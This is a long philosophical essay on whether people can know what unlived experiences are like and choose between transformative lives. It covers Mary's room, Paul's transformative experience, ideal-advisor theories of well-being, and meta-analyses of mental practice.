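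If he is right, more facts and better reasoning wouldn't teach Mary what seeing color is like, for the same reason that reading a book about the lyre doesn't make anyone a lyre player. But people can sometimes acquire an ability in an unusual way. Lewis allows that a person could know the taste of Vegemite without eating any if some artificial process left "counterfeit traces" of the experience in her. A machine with enough information about how brains store such traces might be able to implant one. That would alter her rather than inform her, as would the imagined transfer of patience from a modelled parent to the real one.

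Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis thinks Mary gains more than abilities. For example, she also learns that she is now seeing colours, which she couldn't have known earlier because it wasn't true.

Earl Conee objects that someone can have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. In his example, Martha is extremely good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she knows. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but Conee says she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she actually imagines it. The reverse also seems possible, since someone who can't visualise colours would still know what green is like while staring at a lawn.

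Brie Gertler argues, against Lewis, that people can recognise an experience of red because they know what it is like, rather than the reverse. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* also argues that Lewis's proposal doesn't advance the debate, because anyone who wants to know whether Mary learns a fact still has to look at Mary's case.

These objections weaken Lewis's definition more than his observation that the abilities normally come with the experience. A person choosing how to live also needs these abilities, especially the ability to tell whether she would want to repeat an experience.

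### Acquaintance

In Conee's own account, Mary gains acquaintance, which he treats as a third kind of knowledge beside knowing facts and knowing how to do things. A person is acquainted with something only if they are familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which for a colour quality means experiencing it. So Mary could know every fact about red before she left the room, including which experiences have that quality, and still not be acquainted with it.

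This makes it true almost by definition that facts and reasoning can't give her what she lacks. But Conee's example of Martha suggests that seeing the colour isn't always necessary. Martha has never seen a cherry-red object, but she can visualise the shade by combining a fact about its position with two experiences she has already had. Once she does, she presumably knows what it is like. Imagination can therefore sometimes provide acquaintance when reasoning can't, if the person has suitable experiences to start from.

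On all three accounts, Mary can't gain what she is missing by studying. But others may still be able to know what she would choose. Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety who could predict everything people say and do at a ceremony for the war dead, but would have no idea what the mourners were feeling. A procedure with no experience of red could similarly predict that Mary will want red curtains, although it is harder to predict people whom an experience has changed. The need for acquaintance is therefore a more direct problem for a person who has to choose for herself than for someone predicting her choice.

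### Why a value may be missing

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought this problem to wide attention. Its main example is having a first child. The parent already has two children, so suppose instead that her childless younger sister is deciding whether to have one.

Villiger (2024), in an overview of the debate that is also called *Transformative Experience*, sets out the method of choosing that Paul has in mind. The sister lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each a value (v) and a probability (p), multiplies the two and adds up the results:

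Expected value of an option = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … and so on for every outcome.

She does this for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Paul thinks ordinary people do something roughly like this, and her argument is that the sister can't:

1. To compare having a child with not having one, the sister needs a value for each outcome.
2. Part of that value is subjective value, which depends on what it would be like for her to live the outcome.
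3. She assesses subjective value by imagining the outcome from the inside.
4. She can do this only for kinds of experience that she has already had.
5. Having a child of her own would be a new kind of experience.
6. So she can't fill in its value, and she can't tell which option has the higher expected value.

The restriction to kinds is important. Someone choosing an apple has never eaten that particular one, and it may be a little sweeter than any they have had before. Paul thinks they can still choose, because they already know the main features of the experience. She sorts experiences into ordinary, fairly broad kinds, although few philosophers have discussed exactly where one kind ends and another begins.

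The sister might try to ignore subjective value and rely on what she can assess, such as the cost of childcare or her duty to her ageing parents. Paul replies that the unknown part could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose the parts she can assess favour having a child by 10 points, but the experience itself could add or subtract 40. The 10-point lead is then of little use in deciding. Antti Kauppinen disagrees, holding that people should base such choices on what is objectively valuable, builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Others say that these considerations are often enough for anyone who isn't a "texture fetishist", someone who cares too much about how life feels. That label seems unfair to a person who wonders whether she would be miserable for eighteen years. Villiger sides with Paul.

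Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes something central about them, such as what they care about most. Tasting durian for the first time will probably do only the first. Having a child usually does both, and Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. Moral philosophers, including Sidgwick, Rosati and David Sobel, had noticed such effects earlier, but Paul combined the two kinds of change and argued that together they pose a problem for rational choice.

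Personal transformation adds a separate difficulty. Even if the sister learned exactly what having a child would be like, having one might change the standards by which she judges it. She would then have to decide whether her present or later standards should count, and she may not know what the later ones are.

### What the figure of 69 supplies

She could of course ask people who have had children. Suppose her present life, which she knows well, is worth 60 to her on some scale. Good surveys tell her that having a child is worth 90 to 70% of people like her, and 20 to the other 30%. The expected value of having a child is then

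(0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 20) = 63 + 6 = 69.

Since 69 is more than 60, she should have the child. She didn't have to imagine anything to get this answer. The survey could also be somewhat wrong without changing the advice, because the two options are equal when about 57% of people like her value having a child at 90.

Several philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, think testimony can fill the gap in this way. The sister doesn't know whether she would value having a child at 90 or at 20. Pettigrew treats this as another uncertainty, like next year's rent, to which she can assign probabilities. Other people's reports are evidence about her own values, so when she acts on the 69, she is still acting on what she herself is likely to find worthwhile.

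Paul answers that such a choice might be rational but wouldn't be authentic. She thinks people want to make these decisions by understanding what each future would be like for them and choosing on that basis. The 69 doesn't give the sister that understanding. She will have a life worth either 90 or 20, not 69, and she can't imagine either one. According to Villiger, Paul would object even if the sister somehow knew the exact value of having a child, because acting on that value wouldn't be authentic unless she had reached it by imagining the life.

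That last claim is hard to accept. If the sister knew for certain that she would be deeply glad to have a child, and had one for that reason, it would be strange to tell her that the choice wasn't really hers. John Campbell objects that Paul ties authenticity too closely to knowing what things are like and leaves out considerations beyond the chooser's own experience. Ismael (2019) goes further in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*. She thinks living authentically means staying open to changes one can't foresee, and that someone who changes only as planned never discovers anything new worth wanting.

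Pettigrew's reply therefore looks good enough for finding out which choice is likely to be better. An extrapolation procedure that only has to identify what is good for the sister could use such figures, since its arithmetic doesn't have to be authentic. The figures won't help her if she also wants to understand the life she is choosing.

This calculation depends heavily on who counts as "people like her". Sarah Moss shows why with an example about childbirth, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Suppose half of women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Neither a woman who plans to decline one nor a woman who hasn't decided knows that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. The sister has the same problem with the survey. If only 40% of people who cope badly without sleep value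 having a child at 90, and she copes badly, her own figure is 48 and she should stay as she is. Paul also doubts that people can tell which respondents resemble them in the ways that matter. Better surveys could reduce this serious practical worry, so it doesn't show that only experience can settle the question.

Better surveys wouldn't remove the difficulty about changing values. The contented 70% gave the score of 90 after having children, and they may have stopped caring about things the sister loves. Suppose she is a touring musician and most of them now spend every evening at home. By her present standards, their life might be worth only 45. If the unhappy outcome is still worth 20, the sum is now (0.7 × 45) + (0.3 × 20), or 37.5. That is well below 60, so the advice reverses even though the forecast of what would happen is the same.

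Pettigrew's later work treats such a choice as what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a dilemma between several people, in which the present and future selves each have a claim. In a simple version, the sister would take a weighted average of 37.5 and 69, with more weight on whichever self she thought should count more. The later self would need about 71% of the weight before having a child scored higher than her present life. She cannot learn from a survey of parents whether 71% is too much. Any procedure that consults an improved self requires the same choice of weights, unless it assumes that the later self knows better.

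### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own suggested solution is for the sister to ask whether she wants to discover what having a child is like and who she would become, however it turns out. This discovery has what Paul calls revelatory value, and the sister can judge now how much she wants it.

Few philosophers have accepted this, and Villiger reports three objections. First, if an unknown subjective value can outweigh every other consideration, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, the kind of value discovery has is unclear. If it lies in how the discovery feels, the sister can't assess it in advance, and if it lies elsewhere, it is one of the values that Paul considers insufficient. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help her choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a convent, since she would discover something either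 way.

The first objection seems decisive against curiosity as a general rule for large decisions. A person may be very curious about what it is like to lose a leg, but that is not a good reason to lose one. Still, Paul has identified a real wish. If the sister partly wanted to find out for herself what her ideal life is like, a procedure that gave her a perfect description of it might frustrate that wish.

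Others avoid the problem by rejecting Paul's account of rational choice. Many economists hold that expected values only describe a person's preferences mathematically, and that those preferences are rational if they are consistent. If the sister prefers to have a child and her preferences are consistent, she needs no further information to choose rationally. This standard is easy to meet, but it is little use to anyone who wants to know what would be good for her.

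### Imagining from familiar parts

Critics have probably objected most to step 4 of Paul's argument, the claim that people can imagine only the kinds of experience they have already had. The sister has spent many weekends looking after her sister's children. She knows what it is like to be responsible for a child who won't put on a shoe, to wake at five, and to have a child fall asleep on her arm. Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy both argue that people learn a good deal about parenthood from experiences like these. Nathaniel Sharadin adds that new parents predictably lose sleep and money, and that many childless people, such as graduate students, know how both losses feel.

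Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can predict something about its taste from foods she has eaten. If she has eaten green and red grapes, she can be fairly confident that a yellow one won't taste of fish. If she has never eaten any grapes, she can start from other fruit and be somewhat less confident. There is some evidence that people value unfamiliar options by building on the values of familiar ones.

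Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough related experience may already know what being a parent is like. Having a child wouldn't be epistemically transformative for that person, because she made the important discovery earlier. This is a fair reply, but it limits Paul's claim about parenthood to some people. The sister would have to ask how much her weekends had taught her, and step 5 might be false in her case.

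Amy Kind treats imagining as a skill, which people have to different degrees and can improve with use. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time. A good imaginer can start there and scale up to a weekend, then a month with nobody coming to collect the children, and then years of it. Kind thinks the hard case differs from the easy one only in degree, so in principle someone could imagine it before living through it. If she is right, experiences that people call impossible to imagine may often just require more skill at imagining than most people have.

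Nomy Arpaly blames the failures on our "crappy" imaginations and gives the example of a giraffe drinking coffee. Hardly anyone who pictures this notices that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, even though they could work it out. Arpaly adds that people trust their imaginations too much. A depressed man's family may refuse to believe what he tells them about how he feels because they think they know what a bad mood is like. In both cases experience would correct the mistake quickly, but so might careful listening or a list of things to consider.

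The sister may still not know whether she imagined the right thing. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, explains a worry from Villiger's earlier work. People can always picture something when they think about parenthood, but if they haven't had the relevant kind of experience, they can't tell whether the picture is accurate, and if it is, they were lucky.

Yuri Cath's answer starts from the fact that people reconstruct experiences when they remember them, and get parts wrong. A mother with one child will therefore form an imperfect idea of life with a second. If her idea is still good enough to count as knowing what it will be like, an equally good idea built from babysitting and conversation should count too. Critics must either accept this or say that even the mother doesn't know. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) describes the wider tension between two plausible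 thoughts, that people must have an experience to know what it is like, and that knowing what it is like means knowing the answer to a question.

Cath's comparison works only if the sister's idea is as good as the mother's, and people's record of forecasting their own feelings gives some reason for caution. The sister could partly check her idea by scaling up in small steps. Before her first full weekend with the children, she could write down what she expected it to be like, then compare on Sunday night. If she was right about the weekend and then about a fortnight, her picture of a year would deserve more trust than a guess, partly because she had lived through the fortnight. Her imagination would then be extending practice more than replacing it.

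### Novels, friends and travel

Ismael thinks that Paul's reliance on the Mary thought experiment distorts the subject, because few large decisions resemble tasting Vegemite for the first time. Someone choosing between Tucson and New York already knows a great deal about living in cities and has to work at imagining the rest. In Ismael's view, most of life falls between the obvious and the inaccessible, where people can get better at imagining what it is like to be someone with a different past.

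People come to understand experiences they haven't had partly by living alongside others. Someone who supports a friend through cancer experiences it from her own point of view and, to some extent, the friend's. Novels can take a reader deep into the life of a person quite unlike her, and travel and making different kinds of friends help too. Antony Aumann similarly suggests that art can help people understand what they haven't experienced, or can't. If so, a good novel about early parenthood might prepare the sister better than the survey does, because it would show her how the sleeplessness, boredom and delight affect one another. Zadie Smith writes that her daughter is less a pleasure than a joy, which she describes as a mixture of "terror, pain, and delight". The sister can't tell what that mixture is like from a list of its parts, but a novel might bring her closer to understanding it.

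These claims about what art can do are plausible but rest mostly on examples. A novel can also mislead, since a reader who has never had the experience may not notice when the author gets it wrong. Ismael herself says people's assumptions about others' inner lives are often far off.

Sometimes a person can learn by reflecting on evidence she already has. Iris Murdoch describes a mother who thinks her daughter-in-law is unpolished and undignified. The mother suspects that her own snobbery and disappointment are affecting her view, so she makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as fresh and spontaneous. A kind of reflection was enough here, but it took repeated, honest effort to pay attention, and it was about someone she had met.

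### When a familiar experience changes someone

Randell argues that even experiences that are easy to imagine can transform people. Her example is Andrew, an emergency doctor who has spent years picturing what his patients go through. After an accident he becomes a patient himself. Nothing that happens surprises him, but he comes away with a deeper understanding of patients and more appreciation of his colleagues.

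Randell's more striking examples involve people who already know what the experience is like. Sally has tried several kinds of therapy for depression without success. Encouraged by new friends, she tries another therapist, and after a few sessions she starts to recover and feels like herself for the first time in years. Patrick has lived alone before, but when he does so again after a long relationship ends, the chores feel different and he discovers how much he values independence. Randell concludes that what people learn from an experience depends on their outlook, expectations and company, as well as on whether the experience is new.

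A defender of Paul could say that effective therapy is a different kind of experience from ineffective therapy. Randell replies that if we divide kinds of experience this finely, new kinds are no longer mysterious. Someone who has sat through bad therapy can imagine good therapy far better than Mary can imagine red. This seems right, and it creates trouble for a procedure that tries to improve someone by giving her a sample of every kind of experience, because Sally had already had her samples and they hadn't taught her what she needed to learn.

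The parent has probably had calm mornings too, perhaps on holiday or after nine hours' sleep. She may have learned nothing from them because she put them down to luck. A calm morning could affect her quite differently in the second month of trying, when she could see that she had helped bring it about.

### Where building from known parts stops

Building from known parts works best when the person has the parts and the new experience combines them fairly simply. Martha can imagine cherry red because it lies between burgundy and fire red, which she has seen. Mary has seen only black, white and grey, and no mixture of these gives red. The same seems true of someone who gains a new sense, such as a person born blind who gains sight through surgery. Nearly everyone in the debate except Kind accepts this limit. She suggests that a skilled enough imaginer might manage even these cases, but she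 would need to explain what such a person could start from.

A less obvious limit is that a person can know all the parts of an experience but not their effect, which depends on the order in which they come. Ismael compares a day taken out of a life to a note taken out of a melody. What a day is like for someone depends on years of earlier days, which have shaped what she notices and how she reacts. A small event can also have a large effect, because it can change how she takes the next one, and so on. The sister could imagine a typical Tuesday with a five-year-old in great detail and still picture it as a visitor would.

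Love is a good example of the problem with scaling up. Smiling at someone new, having coffee with them, or having dinner a week later doesn't transform anybody, and each step is easy to imagine from the one before. But people who look back after thirty years together often feel that they couldn't have imagined such closeness at the start. In life, each step changes a person a little, so she takes the next one as a slightly different person. Someone who imagines all the steps in one evening usually doesn't change along the way. She may correctly picture everything that happens and still react to the thirtieth year as someone on a first date would.

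So people may find their own changed reactions the hardest part of a new life to imagine. The parent has already experienced most of what makes up a calm morning, because she knows both screaming and quiet, and both her children have come to her for comfort. It is harder for her to imagine how the missing shoe would seem if she had no wish to win. But she may have a little experience to build on, since she once spent ten minutes cheerfully looking for a shoe that a friend's child had lost at her house.

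## Whether an ideal advisor can compare lives it has not lived

The parent can picture a calm morning, but she finds it hard to picture how the missing shoe would look to her if she didn't want to win. Full-information theories give that task to an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of herself. Because the advisor is supposed to rank every life open to her, it has to know what each one is like from within, including the patient life, the shouting life, one in which she moves to Lisbon and one in which she becomes a nurse.

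Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is "unworkable". Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, and Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, made related criticisms. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that all of these critics took the advisor's purpose to be a "perfect forecast", Sidgwick's phrase for an accurate picture, emotional as well as intellectual, of what an option would be like. The critics doubted that anyone could have such a forecast for every possible life.

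Sobel compares an ideal choice to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers make sure people are equally hungry each time, cleanse their palates between flavours, and vary the order. The testers don't need to know beforehand which flavour people will like best. An advisor comparing lives would similarly need some way to keep its experience of one life from affecting how it judges the next.

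### Learning from reports

If Mary can't learn from her books what red looks like, the advisor probably can't learn from descriptions what it is like to live most lives. This is a problem for the simplest plan, which is to give the advisor a complete description of every life.

The advisor can't rank two lives just by collecting the judgment the person would make of each while living it, without trying to understand the lives. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Both reports are accurate, but together they don't help her decide. Ranking the lives is no easier if she would approve of whichever one she was living, since she would judge each by the standards she held in it, like the contented parents in the sister's survey. The advisor needs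 a view of both lives that doesn't simply repeat what either version of her would say.

### Living the lives in turn

The advisor might instead experience each life in turn and remember them all. According to crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

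Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, and the advisor would have to know what each would be like. But after experiencing a few, it could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody would.

Whole lives can depend on innocence too. A woman who farms on a small island might be content there partly because it has never occurred to her to live anywhere else. An advisor that arrives after thirty years in a city can milk the same cows and watch the same sunsets, but it will keep noticing how quiet everything is, so it learns what the island is like for a former city-dweller rather than for her.

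The ice-cream testers vary the order of the flavors because an aftertaste fades and any remaining effect averages out. The memory of a life doesn't fade as easily. If only one of two lives depends on not having known the other, the advisor can live that one first. If both do, whichever comes first will spoil the other. With a hundred such lives, the advisor would sample only the first accurately. Repeating them wouldn't help because, as Loeb points out, repetition itself can make people bored, bitter or indifferent.

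### Erasing the memories

Sobel therefore considers an advisor with amnesia, which crazy88 and the co-author describe as his most plausible model. The advisor lives the island life, forgets it completely, and then lives the city life just as freshly. After the last life, it regains all its memories and gives its advice.

An advisor that forgets its other lives while living each one can experience each accurately, but it has to judge them with all the memories restored. It then remembers the farmer's contentment alongside another life's concerts and arguments that lasted until three in the morning. An evening on the farm may now seem narrow to it, or wonderfully restful, but neither reaction is the farmer's. If the memories never came back, the advisor could keep the farmer's view of the farm, but it would have nothing to compare the farm with.

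A defender could say that this asks too much, since people easily compare chocolate and strawberry from memory without tasting both at once. But as Norlin explains in his review of Rosati, choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, whereas some choices between lives decide which sensibilities she will have. A memory is a fair sample of a past experience only if the person remembering it can still react roughly as she did then.

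crazy88 and the co-author report two other worries of Sobel's. One is that the treatment might drive the advisor mad, and that any advisor sturdy enough to survive it might be too unlike the actual person to speak for her. This may be true, but it is a guess about a being nobody has met. The other is that an advisor used to near-perfect lives might think the actual person better off dead, as people might think of their own lives after a severe brain injury.

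A comment under crazy88's post, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests that the second worry arises because people tend to feel losses about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the advisor's own life is worth 100 and the parent's is worth 60. The advisor would feel the difference as a loss of 40, which would hurt as much as a gain of 80 to 100 would please. The comment's remedy, which seems enough to answer the worry, is an advisor that assesses each life directly and ignores how far it falls below its own.

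### The advisor's own character

Rosati thinks the advisor's character would still be a problem even if it could have all the experiences. As Norlin explains, she contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of "resolute obtuseness". A person normally has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first and obtuse to appreciate the second.

A man at dinner might tell an old friend that her novel is dull. If he is obtuse, he enjoys speaking plainly and goes home cheerful. If he is sympathetic, he sees her put down her fork and his evening is ruined, though he may later be glad that he noticed and called her the next day. An advisor that notices her reaction can't have the obtuse man's pleasant evening, and one that misses it can't understand why the sympathetic man would rather be someone who notices. Rosati argues that an advisor able to switch completely between the two would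 have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own left to prefer one life to the other.

Norlin replies that she never shows such an advisor to be impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This is a fair reply, since a good novelist can write both men convincingly and still have a view about which it is better to be. But the novelist's view comes from her own character, and another equally perceptive novelist might disagree. Velleman's paper on Brandt had already raised a similar difficulty. Nobody can know everything, so making a person all-knowing would take large changes to her mind, and different ways of doing it might leave her with different desires. One person might therefore have many possible advisors, and the idea of full information would give us no basis for choosing between them.

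Murphy likens this to a complaint about John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know who they were. Critics such as Michael Sandel said that people stripped of their circumstances were too abstract to choose anything. Murphy finds the same thought in Sobel, who says that the limitations that full information removes play a large part in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do". The parent might treasure an hour of reading to her four-year-old because he will be four for only one year. An advisor that has lived through ten thousand childhoods may remember her delight and still think the hour unimportant.

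A defender could reduce the influence of the advisor's character by asking it only to rate how satisfying each life felt. Two advisors who had lived through the dinner could probably agree that the obtuse man enjoyed it more, whatever they thought of him. But a more satisfying life isn't necessarily the one someone should want. The parent might enjoy her mornings more if she stopped minding that her children were afraid of her, but she would be right to ignore an advisor that recommended it.

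### Why the parent should listen

Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed self may lack authority. She thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed self may care about other things. An advisor with enough empathy to understand the friend's hurt may recommend tact, but this may not move a man without empathy, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't be moved to hear that a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the pie. The man could say that the advisor isn't really him. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati also warns that making someone fully informed requires such large changes that the resulting advisor might have character traits that should stop anyone from taking its advice.

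Others accept the same constraint. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own ends. Loeb asks why a person should take any interest in her own good if it weren't connected with her motives. The same question arises if the motives belong to an advisor she doesn't recognise as herself.

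Sobel now defends theories of informed desire as the most plausible available, though he doesn't claim to have answered all the objections, including his own. He says people need not feel alienated from something just because they don't yet want it. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits her now. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice for fear of acquiring an unfamiliar desire. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so the theory can take account of who she wants to be. He also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial.

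Counting ideals suits the parent well, since patience is one of hers. Calling the changes beneficial is less convincing, because it isn't clear whose standards make them so. In the same comment under crazy88's post, the writer points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that opinion to count as a reason for giving him any. A person would want more of either butter pecan or heroin after trying it, but hardly anyone minds coming to like butter pecan, and most people would be horrified to become an addict. So a changed self's approval carries little weight unless the present person could also accept the change. Rosati allows something close to this. On Shemmer's account, she says we can accept the advisor's authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better view.

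### Asking less of the advisor

Most of the problems so far come from requiring the advisor to have full information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories on which the advisor knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Sobel notes that other philosophers already require less than full information. Bernard Williams requires only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

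A modest advisor doesn't need to live ten thousand lives, so it can keep a recognisable character, but it may be wrong. If the parent's advisor knows only what she could find out this week, it may have no better idea than she does of what patience is like. That gap is serious for a theory that defines her good by what the advisor says, because the advisor is then supposed to be correct, but it may be tolerable for a procedure that only estimates her good.

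crazy88 and the co-author use this difference to defend a proposal based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, form a parliament, where they vote and trade votes. No version needs amnesia, because none lives more than one life. crazy88 and the co-author admit that no member can compare its life with all the others, so some members may overrate or underrate parts of their own. They also admit that choosing members at random could produce a parliament of the mad if most of the possible lives ended in madness.

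Railton's advisor can allow for the differences between itself and the actual person, so it can recommend that she look up film times it already knows. But Shemmer asks what standard the advisor uses to make this adjustment. If it wants leisure for itself and hard work for her, we would conclude that it is perverse, not that hard work is good for her. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, since to be benevolent is to want what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

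Shemmer also tries to pin down what the advisor is wishing for, using someone about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade that he takes for gin. If the advisor wants him suddenly to lose his desire for the drink, with no new information, it is wishing for an inexplicable jump in his mind. If it imagines him with all its own information, he becomes the same as the advisor, and there was no point in separating them. Shemmer's best version adds two conditions. On this version, something is good for a person if and only if:

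1. his fully informed self, considering his situation, could reasonably want him to desire it,
2. on the assumption that he knows the advisor wants this,
3. which requires that the advisor could justify the desire to him or to someone he has reason to trust.

On this version of Railton's theory, the advisor can give good advice about a glass of petrol, because the drinker already wants to stay alive and the advisor could show him evidence of what is in the glass. The advisor can't advise someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream to try vanilla. It has tried both and prefers vanilla, but in Shemmer's view the experience only caused that preference. It doesn't justify passing the preference on, because vanilla serves no aim that the other person already has. The same is true of an advisor that has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permitted but didn't require. Shemmer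 concludes that even the best version of Railton's theory fails to match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

The verdict on vanilla is hard to believe, since most people would think a friend with similar tastes had given them a good reason to try it. Shemmer answers that this relies on a standing desire for pleasure, which a desire theory was meant to explain and so can't assume. That is a problem for defining a person's good, but someone who only wants to find out what would be good for the parent can assume that she likes pleasure. They can still use Shemmer's conditions to test a changed self's authority, since it is reasonable to trust that self more when it can explain its advice in terms of something the present person cares about.

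### A practised self as the advisor

If the advisor only has to compare the parent as she is with the parent after two years of practising patience, it no longer needs to know about Lisbon or nursing. The advisor could be the practised parent herself, who has lived both ways and remembers both. Sobel traces full-information theories partly to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her. The practised parent comes fairly close to being such a person.

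The order of the two lives no longer matters much either. If the shouting mornings had any quality that depended on never having known calm ones, she experienced it, because she lived those mornings first, and her memory doesn't have to be erased. But she has not lived the life she would have had without the practice. Her children are now six and eight, and the shouting might have eased anyway as they grew up. Whether it would have is mostly a question of fact, and evidence about other families could help to answer it.

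Her memory is less dependable. She may recall the old mornings with so much shame that she forgets how often everyone was laughing by the time they reached the school gate. A diary would correct some of this, but it would help less where practice has changed what she can enjoy. Someone who trains her voice for two years may no longer be able to sing along to the car radio without hearing every flat note. She knows she used to love it, but she can't get the pleasure back to weigh it against what she has gained. This is the returning amnesiac's difficulty on a small scale, and it seems likely to arise wherever practice makes someone more discerning. The difficulty is probably smaller with patience than with singing, though a parent who has learned to notice fear may no longer be able to enjoy the rough teasing that used to make breakfast fun.

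A practised self also has a definite character, so it avoids Rosati's worry about an advisor without one. But the practice that informed its judgement also shaped its preferences. Like the boy who learned to enjoy cruelty in a gang, it may describe accurately what each life is like and still be a poor guide for the person it used to be.

The parent's case is better because she wanted to be patient before she began. When her practised self tells her that the younger child no longer flinches, she already accepts that as a reason. It can also explain the lesson she didn't expect, that some anger is appropriate, by describing the afternoon when she smiled calmly through a fight and the smaller child felt abandoned. She could disagree, but the advice appeals to her own concern for both children. But suppose the practice included meditation, and after two years she wanted to leave her family and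 live in a monastery. Her practised self would have experienced both lives and might be calm, well informed and sincere, but the parent could still reasonably reply that this isn't the person she was trying to become.

Comparing two courses of practice brings back more of the original problem. If she spent the two years training as an army officer instead, she might learn to give orders that frighten people and not to dwell on their faces. Both the officer and the patient parent would remember the shouting mornings and could say what had improved, but neither would have lived the other's two years. An advisor that tried to live both would meet Rosati's difficulty again, because the patient parent has trained herself to notice the frightened faces that the officer has learned to ignore.

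## What mental rehearsal does and does not teach

The practised parent learned to notice her children's frightened faces over two years of real mornings. The parent as she is now might hope to learn some of this faster by lying in bed at night and picturing the search for the shoe. Psychologists have studied this kind of rehearsal since the 1930s, though mostly with simpler skills, such as shooting a basketball, putting a golf ball or playing a short piano exercise. These skills are very different from patience, but learning them is much easier to measure because researchers can, for example, count successful shots and putts.

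Psychologists use "motor imagery" for imagining a movement without making it, and "mental practice" for doing this repeatedly to improve. Mental practice is probably the best-studied form of imagined practice.

### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know whether beginners can get better at shooting a basketball by imagining it. They count how many shots each person makes, then divide everyone at random into four groups. One group practises on the court. Another sits in a quiet room and imagines shooting for a set time. A third does some of each, usually half and half, and the control group does neither. Everyone then retakes the shooting test. Most experiments on mental practice are variants of this design, according to Feltz, Landers and Becker in *A Revised Meta-analysis of the Mental Practice Literature on Motor Skill Learning*.

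The control group is needed because people often do better on a test the second time, having practiced the first time. If the group that imagines practicing improves by five shots and the control group by two, imagining probably accounts for only three of the five. The better experiments also give the control group an irrelevant activity, so that its members attend as many sessions as everyone else.

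Some experiments count baskets and others measure seconds or centimetres, so reviewers convert the results into effect sizes, which can be compared and, in a meta-analysis, averaged across many experiments. Feltz and colleagues divide a group's average improvement by the standard deviation of its scores before practice, a measure of how widely individual scores were spread. If the standard deviation is 10 shots and the group's average rises by 7.5 shots, the effect size is 0.75. Other reviewers divide the gap between two groups' averages after practice by the spread of individual scores. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* (2025) gives the usual labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8, but describes the cut-offs as rather arbitrary.

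### How much people improve

In a 1983 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Feltz and Landers found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations for mental practice compared with no practice. In the basketball example, the mental group would end up about five shots ahead of the controls. That review left out physical practice, so they and Betsy Becker produced the revised version, which covers 48 studies and all four groups. People who practised physically improved by an average of 0.79 standard deviations, or about eight shots. The combined group improved by 0.62, the mental group by 0.47 and the control group by 0.22.

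The 0.47 and the earlier 0.48 measure different things, though Feltz and colleagues treat them as a close match. The 0.48 was how far people who imagined the skill outperformed people who hadn't practised, while the 0.47 is how much the imaginers improved on their own earlier scores. The controls improved by 0.22 without practising, and subtracting that leaves 0.25 for mental practice and 0.57 for physical practice. By that reckoning, people who imagined the skill got a little under half the benefit of physically practising it.

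Any average of this kind may also be too high because of publication bias. Researchers who find that mental practice works are more likely to write up and publish their results than researchers who find nothing. Feltz and colleagues made some effort to avoid this, since half of the 96 sources they found were unpublished, though only 55 gave results they could convert into effect sizes.

Another meta-analysis, by Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994), covered 35 studies and found an average effect of 0.527, according to *Learning motor actions via imagery* (Frank, Kraeutner and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper adds that mental practice usually achieves less than the same amount of physical practice. *Does mental practice still enhance performance?* (Toth, McNeill and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 1994 analysis with 37 studies published between 1995 and 2018 and found an effect of 0.419, or 0.264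 after correcting for publication bias. The corrected figure is about half of the 1994 one, which in basketball terms cuts the mental-practice group's lead from about five shots to fewer than three.

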